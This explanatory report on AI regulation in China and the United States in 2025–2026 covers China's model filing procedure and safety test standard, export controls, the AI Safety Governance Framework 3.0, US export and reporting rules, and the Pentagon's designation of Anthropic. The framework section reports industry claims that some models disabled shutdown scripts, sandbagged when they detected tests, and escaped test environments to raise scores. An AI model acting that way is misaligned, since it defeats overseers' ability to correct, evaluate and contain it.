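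The best-known order of 2026 prohibited the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made an early AI agent. Manus had moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the firm for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, according to 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article about China's supposed "AI ban". The office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, part of the state planning commission, issued the order in April 2026 and told the parties to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

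That office works under security-review measures that two ministries issued in 2020, so a departmental rule was enough to unwind a multibillion-dollar deal. None of the AI rules in the table was involved.

### The export controls of October 2026

荣 sees the Manus case as a push towards the next step, Announcement No. 48, which China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry issued on 16 October 2026. The official text (商务部, 2026) contains a proposal and a binding duty, but news reports about an "AI ban" tended not to distinguish the two clearly.

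The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. AI accounts for 23 of the additions, which cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register on the ministry's website before it exports any of the listed technologies. Exports already under way must also be registered. The requirement covers transfers of ownership to a foreign party, licences for use abroad, and cases where the owner or controller of the technology becomes foreign, as would have happened with Manus. The company must identify the recipient and state the destination, intended use and expected value. The announcement includes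 no approval step or penalty, so any punishment would have to come from the Foreign Trade Law or the State Council's regulations on technology trade.

A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text from the state broadcaster, that companies must judge for themselves whether a technology is on China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The ministry wants the register partly to gauge demand for such exports.

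The proposed catalogue has 14 prohibited items and 26 restricted ones across the three fields. The prohibited AI items include technology for generating malicious code, models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law), and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

According to 荣, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

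- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The compute figure matches the one in President Biden's revoked executive order. Under the ranking condition, a model's place in the top ten can change because a competitor released something better. Different rankings also disagree, so a company would need the ministry to specify which one counts. The draft also restricts models of any size trained on "important data", one level below core data.

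A separate threshold for agents would restrict planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 linked steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps. Another covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together, and a third covers agents that can use at least 200 outside tools. These thresholds are odd in a trade catalogue because the results depend heavily on the test and developers improve them within months. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

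The controls would apply when restricted technology itself leaves China, so ordinary foreign customers would notice little. The spokesperson said that the controls do not cover access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model, or use through apps, websites and subscription software. They would cover installing a restricted model on computers abroad, although a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

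The proposed controls are looser for open models. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies releasing new models openly would receive automatic licences, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site Caixin (财新网). 荣 writes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below the size limit but ranks in the top ten, and that it is exempt because DeepSeek has published all its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the size limit and closed, so the public-domain exception would not apply to it.

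Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, described the controls on 29 October as "not the end of open weight". That seems right for now. China gains much from open releases, including goodwill abroad and possibly more business for its cloud companies, as Tech Policy Press pointed out. By 23 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. However, the proposal would require every new large open model to go through the ministry's licensing procedure, and the ministry could later stop granting licences automatically.

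The two ministries have used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, they added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. The catalogue also has a stronger legal basis than most of the CAC's rules, because Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law expressly requires the commerce ministry to draw it up with other departments.

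### A clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature has added much less. The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, lists things the state will do, such as supporting computing power and improving ethical standards, but puts no new duty on companies.

The same amendment's changes to penalties probably matter more to AI companies than its article that mentions AI. It raised the maximum fine for network operators to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases. The generative AI measures set no fines, but under Article 21 regulators apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. A chatbot company that breaks both the measures and the Cybersecurity Law could therefore face a fine 100 times the usual ceiling for a departmental rule.

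### Whether China should have an AI law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan dropped it and referred more generally to legislative work on the healthy development of AI. Official plans for 2026 include research on AI legislation and speeding it up. They are more favorable to a law than the 2025 plan but set no date.

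Chinese scholars have published their own drafts of an AI law. A team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023. It would create a national AI office and a "negative list" of risky products that need a permit, while other products would need only a filing. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and colleagues released another draft in March 2024, with extra duties for "critical" AI and lighter liability for open-source developers. Concordia AI's newsletter still covered expert drafts in October 2026.

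The best argument for a statute is that ministries cannot do some of the things these drafts propose. Departmental rules cannot create permits, and the basic rules of civil law are reserved for the legislature. A ministry can require a company to label a video, but it cannot decide who pays when an AI system injures someone or shield an open-source developer from a lawsuit. Supporters also say one law would reduce overlap. A company offering an AI companion now has to follow the recommendation, deep synthesis, generative AI and companion rules and deal with several ministries.

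Opponents reply that the technology is changing too quickly for a comprehensive statute, and that general laws on data, contracts and product liability already cover many harms. They prefer what Chinese lawyers call "small, fast and flexible" legislation, meaning short rules on single problems. The companion rules are an example, since the NPC would be unlikely to debate details such as two-hour reminders. Opponents also worry that a broad law would burden Chinese companies trying to catch up with American ones, and they cite the EU's AI Act as a warning.

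The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a short statute on liability, permits and the division of work between ministries would not stop the CAC from writing narrow rules on companions or labels. The harder question is which ministry would lead. The CAC now oversees public chatbots, the commerce ministry oversees exports, and the planning commission oversees foreign takeovers. A national AI office like the one Zhou's team proposed would have to take some of that power from them.

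## China's filing of algorithms and models before release

The ministry rules of 2022 and 2023 created the duty to file, but most details of the procedure come from application templates, a technical standard and the practice of the CAC's local offices. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reconstructs the procedure from official documents and compares it with a British register. It classifies the Chinese system as approval before market entry, although the Chinese word for filing, *beian*, ordinarily means putting something on record.

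Imagine a start-up in Hangzhou that has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public.

### Who has to file

The start-up has nothing to file while only its own staff use the chatbot. The duty to file begins at public launch and applies only to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization".

That phrase comes from the regulation of social media. In 2018 the CAC and the police ministry issued rules on security assessments that list forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming, and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to do particular things. A chatbot that answers one person at a time does not fit that list well. But Pi and colleagues write that in practice the filing duty applies to every public-facing AI service in China, including image generators and programming interfaces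 open to users, even if a foreign company developed the system. The start-up should therefore assume it has to file.

The filing requirements also depend on whose model the chatbot runs on. A company whose product uses an API to call a model someone else has already filed only needs to register the product with the local CAC office. The start-up trained its own model, so it must file both the algorithm and the model.

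| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An algorithm used in an online service | A generative AI service and the model behind it | An application that calls a model already filed |
| Where it happens | The CAC's online system | Online and at the local CAC office, with completion at the national CAC | The local CAC office |
| How officials review it | They check the documents | They hold consultations and test the model | They keep a record, without approving the substance first |
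| What the company receives | A filing number | A filing number | A launch number |

### The algorithm filing

The start-up completes this filing entirely online. It uploads its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, a signed letter of commitment, and proof that its website or app has the ordinary internet record or licence. It also describes the product, how users reach each function, how many people use the product each month and how it protects minors.

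The main document is a safety self-assessment. The CAC has seven templates, each for a different type of algorithm. A video app's recommendation algorithm needs safeguards for content diversity, while an algorithm that assigns delivery jobs needs an evaluation of its decisions. The template for generative AI services covers the security of the model and its data, users' rights and the handling of harmful content.

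Article 24 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms lets a provider launch a service and then file within ten working days. Article 25 gives regulators 30 working days to process a complete file. But app stores have made it hard to launch first. Some have removed apps that lacked a filing and now require an algorithm number before they list a new app.

Some cities also pay companies to file. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for each algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. That is ten times the largest fine a ministry can normally set in its own rules. The subsidy gives small companies a reason to file early and probably inflates the number of entries.

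### The model filing and its missing legal basis

For the model filing, the start-up also submits its user agreement, its rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It then meets with its local CAC office in person. Officials consult with the company and test the model, and may do so over several rounds before they are satisfied.

Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage. Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules, but it does not mention a second filing for the model or tests by a local office. The procedure that has developed from this duty to file works as a licence, which a ministry rule cannot create.

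Algorithm filings have a deadline of 30 working days, but the 2023 measures set no deadline for model filings. If the local office keeps asking for changes, a start-up may never receive a formal refusal that it could challenge in court. The missing legal basis also lets officials add a new test without amending a rule.

The best available figure for the waiting time comes from Beijing. City officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had completed 216 model filings by then, more than anywhere else in China. Less experienced offices may well take longer, and the average may not include the time companies spend preparing test questions.

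### The safety standard behind the tests

The start-up prepares for the tests with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but in practice companies treat it as the benchmark for model filing. The text, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists companies that take the tests among its drafters, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

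An appendix sorts the content that a chatbot should not produce into 31 types of risk, in five groups.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Keywords per type, at least | Test questions per type, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
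| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, defamation, endangering someone's health | None | 20 |
| Accuracy in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine, finance or counselling | None | 20 |

The start-up needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and has to update the list every week. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to spread the other 7,500. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly.

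The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, the company samples it and rejects it if more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" material. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

The company then tests the model itself. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the answers, then repeats the process using software to judge them. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

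A separate test covers refusals. The start-up writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tests it on at least 300 of each. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse anything political.

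All these pass rates are averages over the whole sample, so a chatbot can pass while failing every question about one type of risk. Suppose the start-up has a bank of 2,000 questions and 20 of them concern trade secrets. A random draw of 1,000 would include about ten of those, so a chatbot that gave away trade secrets every time would lose about one percentage point. Similarly, if 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal test concern one type of risk, the chatbot could answer all 20, refuse everything else and still score 96%. The standard describes these methods as references, and a local office can presumably be stricter.

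Other requirements are closer to ordinary software security. The company has to check its model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), keep the computers used for training separate from those that serve users, and prepare for emergencies. Users must be able to opt out of having their conversations used for training within four clicks of the main screen. A model that runs on a phone needs its own keyword filter and safety logs, because the company cannot monitor it from a server.

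It is unclear how closely officials check what companies submit. The translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures, given the competition between Chinese developers. Pi and colleagues worked mainly from public documents and could not observe how officials verify the submissions.

### After the number arrives

Once the start-up has its filing number, it must display the number and the model's name in a prominent place or on the product's details page. It must report changes to the filed information within ten working days. If it closes the service, it must cancel the filing within 20 working days.

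Both periods start when the event occurs, so the start-up reports a change after making it. The rules do not specify when an upgraded model counts as a new one. The standard requires a new internal safety assessment after an important upgrade, but the company decides whether an upgrade is important and judges the result of the assessment.

Few upgrades seem to reach the public record. In September and October 2026 the CAC listed one change to a filed service, when its list had more than 1,100 services. Chinese developers release new versions far more often than that. Perhaps a new version does not usually count as a change to the filing, or perhaps the CAC does not publish most of the changes it receives. Adding a new kind of device does seem to count as a change, since Apple completed a filing in China to extend Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline of 9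 November carried by 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### Three series of numbers

The algorithm filing, the model filing and the registration each have a separate count. Pi and colleagues compiled a list of algorithm filings from the Word documents that the CAC posts in batches. By November 2025 the list had 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other bodies. About 67% were for generative AI services and another 20% for companies that supply the technology to others. Three-quarters of the filers had one entry, while Tencent had 33 and ByteDance 23.

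The CAC (国家网信办) reports the other two series together. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert gives those for February 2026. The June figures come from 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The CAC's latest notice is *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November.

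| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 第一财经 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 国家网信办 |

Adding the algorithm series to the others would count some services twice. The Hangzhou start-up's chatbot, for example, would appear in the algorithm series for its algorithm and again in the list of filed services. The algorithm series also includes news feeds, search engines and delivery apps that have no generative model. In November 2025 it had some 3,900 entries for generative AI services, about five times the number of services that had completed a model filing by the end of that year. Many of the companies behind these entries probably use another company's model.

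Registrations are growing faster than filings. In 2025, companies filed 446 services and registered 330 applications. In the first ten months of 2026, they filed 497 and registered 520. More companies are building on models that others have already filed, so a larger share of new products reaches the public through registration, the lighter procedure.

None of these counts measures how many powerful models China has. In November 2025, DeepSeek had two entries in the algorithm series, while Xiaobing, a chatbot company that came out of Microsoft's Asian research lab, had 14. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the release that made the company famous.

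### The British register

The United Kingdom also has a compulsory register of algorithms, but it covers tools that government bodies use, such as software that helps officials make decisions about the public. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which sets out what the register must record, began as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. By 2025 the register held about 80 records.

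Chinese officials receive far more technical material than a British department publishes about its own tools, but the public sees only six items, including the algorithm's name, purpose and filing number. A British department fills in a template on what the tool does, what data it uses, how people review its results and what could go wrong, and nearly all of this goes into a searchable public register online. No regulator approves the entry, and a department that skips the register can still use its tool without formal penalty.

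One British record shows what can go wrong when no one checks filings. In 2022, two police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, registered a tool for grading the risk of future domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors in the record and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. Pi and colleagues found that the police had not added the assessment by 2025, and had to learn from other sources that the tool was on hold.

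A tracker that counts AI rules could list both China and Britain as having a "mandatory algorithm register", although the Chinese register can keep a private company's product off the market, while the British one records what the state has already chosen to use.

### What the filing misses at the frontier

The model filing has no compute threshold, so the Hangzhou start-up and the country's strongest laboratories prepare the same documents and must meet the same pass rates. The start-up's chatbot may pose no danger beyond an occasional offensive answer. A leading model could also help an attacker break into computer networks, which the standard does not test for.

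Pi and colleagues describe the model filing as aimed at a model's technical capability and the resulting risks. The standard offers little support for the claim about capability, because its pass rates measure the training data and the chatbot's answers and refusals, not how much the model can do. A question bank is also a poor way to find out whether a model would deceive its testers or resist being switched off.

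The standard's 31 types of risk do not include help with biological weapons or loss of human control over an AI system. An official could probably treat instructions for making a nerve agent as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. But the standard does not require test questions about such weapons, and ordinary test-writers would not know which answers were dangerous.

The 2025 standard grew out of a technical document from February 2024, which told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The document also warned of misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits these warnings, though it has more detail on almost everything else.

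The exemption for internal use also applies to the months when only the developer's own engineers run a new model. The standard does not clearly cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights for others to run, because it defines a service as providing generated content to the public.

### The Safety Governance Framework

The CAC has given these dangers some attention. Under its guidance, TC260, the committee responsible for the filing standard, has published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, one each September since 2024. They cover much more than the standard does.

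The first version, in 2024, warned that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0, in 2025, expanded that warning. China Daily quoted its explanation that training data may include basic knowledge about such weapons, which extremists could use to design and make them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the risks covered had evolved significantly, alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on content.

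The third version appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles and calls for keeping AI under human control at all times. Its preface warns that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people may not be able to foresee or control how fast or in what direction it develops.

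The framework also cites industry reports that some models have disabled shutdown scripts to keep working on a task, and that others have deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. According to these reports, some models have also broken out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. A separate section warns that AI agents could start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal. Unlike the filing, the framework has guidelines for research and development, before any public launch.

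The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law called it a guide rather than a compulsory law in an interview with state television, republished by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He added that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. A local CAC office could therefore raise concerns from the framework during a model filing, but a company that failed to address them would not have broken a rule.

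Other official documents give these risks less weight. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank considered loss of control possible but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The government's arms control white paper mentioned AI's role in dual-use chemicals but not its other possible uses in weapons or cyberattacks. Framework 3.0 is newer than both and treats the risks as much more serious, so the official view may have shifted during 2026.

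### A gate or a censorship check

The optimistic view is that China has already built the hard part of a frontier licensing system. Companies cannot lawfully open a chatbot to the public without a filing number, they submit technical documents, and local officials have experience testing models. Pi and colleagues call the system "regulatory scaffolding" because officials can keep adding requirements to the same procedure. Officials started with recommendation algorithms in 2022, then added rules for deepfakes, generative AI and labels. The November 2026 notice included three services that run on phones and one designed for human-like interaction.

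Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, on version 2.0, argues that the CAC uses TC260 to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. On this view, the framework shows what future tests may cover. TC260 could add a risk from the framework to the filing standard without a legislative vote or even a new ministry rule.

The pessimistic view is that the filing is a censorship check with some consumer protection attached. The blocked keywords need to cover only two groups of risk, core socialist values and discrimination, and the list of risks opens with subverting state power. Every expansion so far has added another kind of product, while the tests have remained focused on content. The standard's 31 types of risk do not include weapons, although it came out in April 2025, seven months after the first framework and 14 months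 after the technical document that warned about them.

The pessimists describe the current filing more accurately. The optimists are right that it could do more, but adding biological weapons to the list as a 32nd type of risk would change little by itself. If 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 covered biological weapons, a model could give dangerous help on every one and still pass. A useful test would need its own pass rate, questions written by specialists, and officials with skills that a content regulator has had little reason to develop. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

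TC260 can change the tests, but it cannot extend the filing duty to models that a company uses only internally. The seven bodies that issued the 2023 measures would have to amend Article 2 to do that, and those that promote the AI industry have good reason to keep the exemption.

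## United States: export rules, reporting orders and a supplier designation

The United States has no filing system like China's. Federal officials have instead regulated the developers of the largest models under laws that Congress passed to manage defence production, exports and government purchasing. Between 2023 and 2026, without any further vote in Congress, they ordered companies to report large training runs, wrote a licence requirement for exports of chips and model files, and excluded one developer from the Pentagon's supply chain.

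### The duty to report large training runs

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or planning to develop, powerful general-purpose models. Until the department set its own definition, this meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, safety test results and measures to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft.

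Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to make the duty binding on companies. The act dates from the Korean War and is best known for letting the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Section 705 also lets the government demand information from companies to study whether American industry can meet defence needs. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a large AI company, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously.

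In January 2024 the Commerce Department began demanding the information from developers. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a general rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would tell BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, and BIS would follow up with questions. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second would also have to report. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. Hinckley Allen, another law firm, noted that BIS expected the rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology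 companies".

The reporting duty covered models during training, a stage that China's filing system leaves out. It gave officials information but did not let them stop a training run or delay a launch. Critics objected that Congress had written section 705 to let the government study factories and supplies, not to supervise software safety. No court ruled on that objection.

Public comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. Donald Trump, whose platform included repealing Biden's order, won the presidency the next month and revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The reporting duty had existed for less than 15 months. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could restore the duty by executive order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

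### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, BIS announced a far more ambitious measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Its main legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses and makes the Commerce Department responsible for licences. Anyone who deliberately breaks the controls can face up to 20 years in prison.

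Earlier rules had restricted advanced chips mainly for China and other countries that worried Washington. The new one required a licence for most of the world and then made exceptions. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries:

- Tier 1 was the United States' closest partners, 18 allies including the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, which could buy chips almost freely.
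- Tier 2 was most of the rest of the world, where BIS capped the number of chips. A country could raise its cap through an agreement with Washington, and a data-centre company could get more by meeting security and reporting requirements.
- Tier 3 was the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, which could not buy advanced chips at all.

The basic cap for a Tier 2 country was equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years. Tier 2 included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India. American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country.

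The rule also restricted the export of model weights, which no country had done before. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computers can run it without the developer's permission. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It also covered some weights that companies produced abroad using chips made with American technology. An exception let companies from the United States and its closest allies move their own weights to most countries without a licence.

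BIS did not control models whose weights were already public, or closed models less powerful than the best open model. Foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model over the internet. China's proposed export controls have similar exemptions, and both governments seem to have concluded that controlling a file anyone can download is pointless.

The licence requirement for weights was a security measure that applied only to moving weights abroad or giving them to certain foreigners. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and release it to the American public without BIS's permission.

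### A withdrawal without a repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine (2025) reported that officials had told enforcement staff not to apply it, and that a formal notice and a replacement would follow. Nvidia had campaigned against the rule. Kharon, a research company that covers sanctions and trade controls, reported that BIS adopted similar arguments, saying the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

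However, the announcement did not repeal the regulation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the announcement under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO treated the blanket refusal to enforce as a rule itself, so the Commerce Department should have sent it to Congress.

The law firm Pillsbury concluded in 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take in ignoring it. The risk was probably small because, although a later administration could in principle pursue old breaches, a company could point to a public statement that BIS would not enforce the rule.

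For a year and a half, the regulations contained a worldwide licensing system that the responsible agency had disowned. A tracker could reasonably have listed the rule as in force, based on the text of the regulations, or as no longer in force, based on press releases.

### The export rules in force in late 2026

The replacement was an interim final rule, which means the agency takes comments after the rule is in force. It took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores the earlier licence requirements for chips going to countries, including China, that raise national-security, missile or arms-embargo concerns. That suggests the worldwide requirement for chips stayed in the regulations until then and has now formally ended.

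The rule also requires a licence for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears buyers there will pass the chips on to others. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in those countries without a licence, but the exporter has to report the sale.

Its other main change concerns remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can rent time on them in a foreign data centre. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule listed some cloud services for training foreign models as a "red flag", a sign that a provider might be helping someone break the controls. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that providing chips or cloud services to train models for Chinese companies might require a licence. The November 2026 rule goes further and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies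 from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The definition of "significant" will matter a great deal to cloud companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

The new rule concentrates on chips, and the status of the licence requirement for model weights is less clear. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the requirement, and no licensing of weights has since affected American developers in practice. A company planning to install a closed frontier model on foreign servers would still want a lawyer to check whether the requirement remains in the regulations.

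It is also unusually hard to say who wrote the November rule. BIS (2026) issued it, and the 2018 act puts the Commerce Department in charge of export licences. But according to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's own security staff, wrote and directed the rule. A table of issuing agencies would list only the Commerce Department.

### Public comments, judges and *Loper Bright*

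The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most American agencies to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before they adopt or repeal a rule. This process often takes more than a year. Anyone the rule harms can go to court, and a judge can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a step or reasoned badly.

The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements on public comment and its provisions on judicial review. BIS could therefore impose the AI Diffusion Rule without first publishing a proposal, and put the November 2026 rule into force on the day of publication. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute, but it cannot bring the ordinary claim that BIS failed to justify its decision.

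Defenders of the exemption usually argue that a warning would let foreign buyers stockpile chips during the comment period, and that judges are badly placed to weigh secret intelligence. These arguments are reasonable for a ban on a particular chip, but weaker for a rule like the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave companies four months to comply and set quotas for most of the world.

The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the general rulemaking procedure but requires at least 30 days for public comment, and BIS allowed exactly 30 for the reporting rule. The Act also allows judicial review. If BIS had finished the rule, a company could have asked a court whether the Act's power to study industry covers regular reports on AI safety tests.

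The Supreme Court made such a challenge easier in June 2024. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* case, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, herring fishing companies objected to a federal rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. The statute did not clearly allow or forbid this. The court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

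*Loper Bright* leaves Congress free to give an agency discretion explicitly, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" limits. A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within that power and explained its choice. The decision threatens agencies most when they apply an old statute to something Congress had not foreseen, as the reporting duty did. It matters much less for export controls, because the 2018 act explicitly gives the executive wide discretion and keeps most complaints out of court. An administration that wants to regulate frontier AI without Congress is therefore on safer legal ground if it can present the measure as an export control.

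### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The third measure was an order against one company, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Its contract barred the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department wanted Anthropic to relax these terms, and Anthropic refused.

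In a social media post on 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed with a post directing the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither post cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine 2026, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*). The legal documents came later, in letters that Anthropic received on 4 March. The letters relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts.

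| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and the heads of the armed services | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it can exclude a supplier from | Defence contracts for sensitive systems | The agency's contracts and subcontracts for information technology |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
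| Result | Blocked in March 2026, then found unconstitutional in August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025. It judged that Claude raised real questions about a supplier's reliability, but that the designation went beyond what the statutes allow.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under section 3252 on 26 March, and the government appealed. The government had already told the court that the designation was narrower than the public statements suggested. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, it conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could use it under a general licence to write software for the department's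 national-security systems. In August the court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

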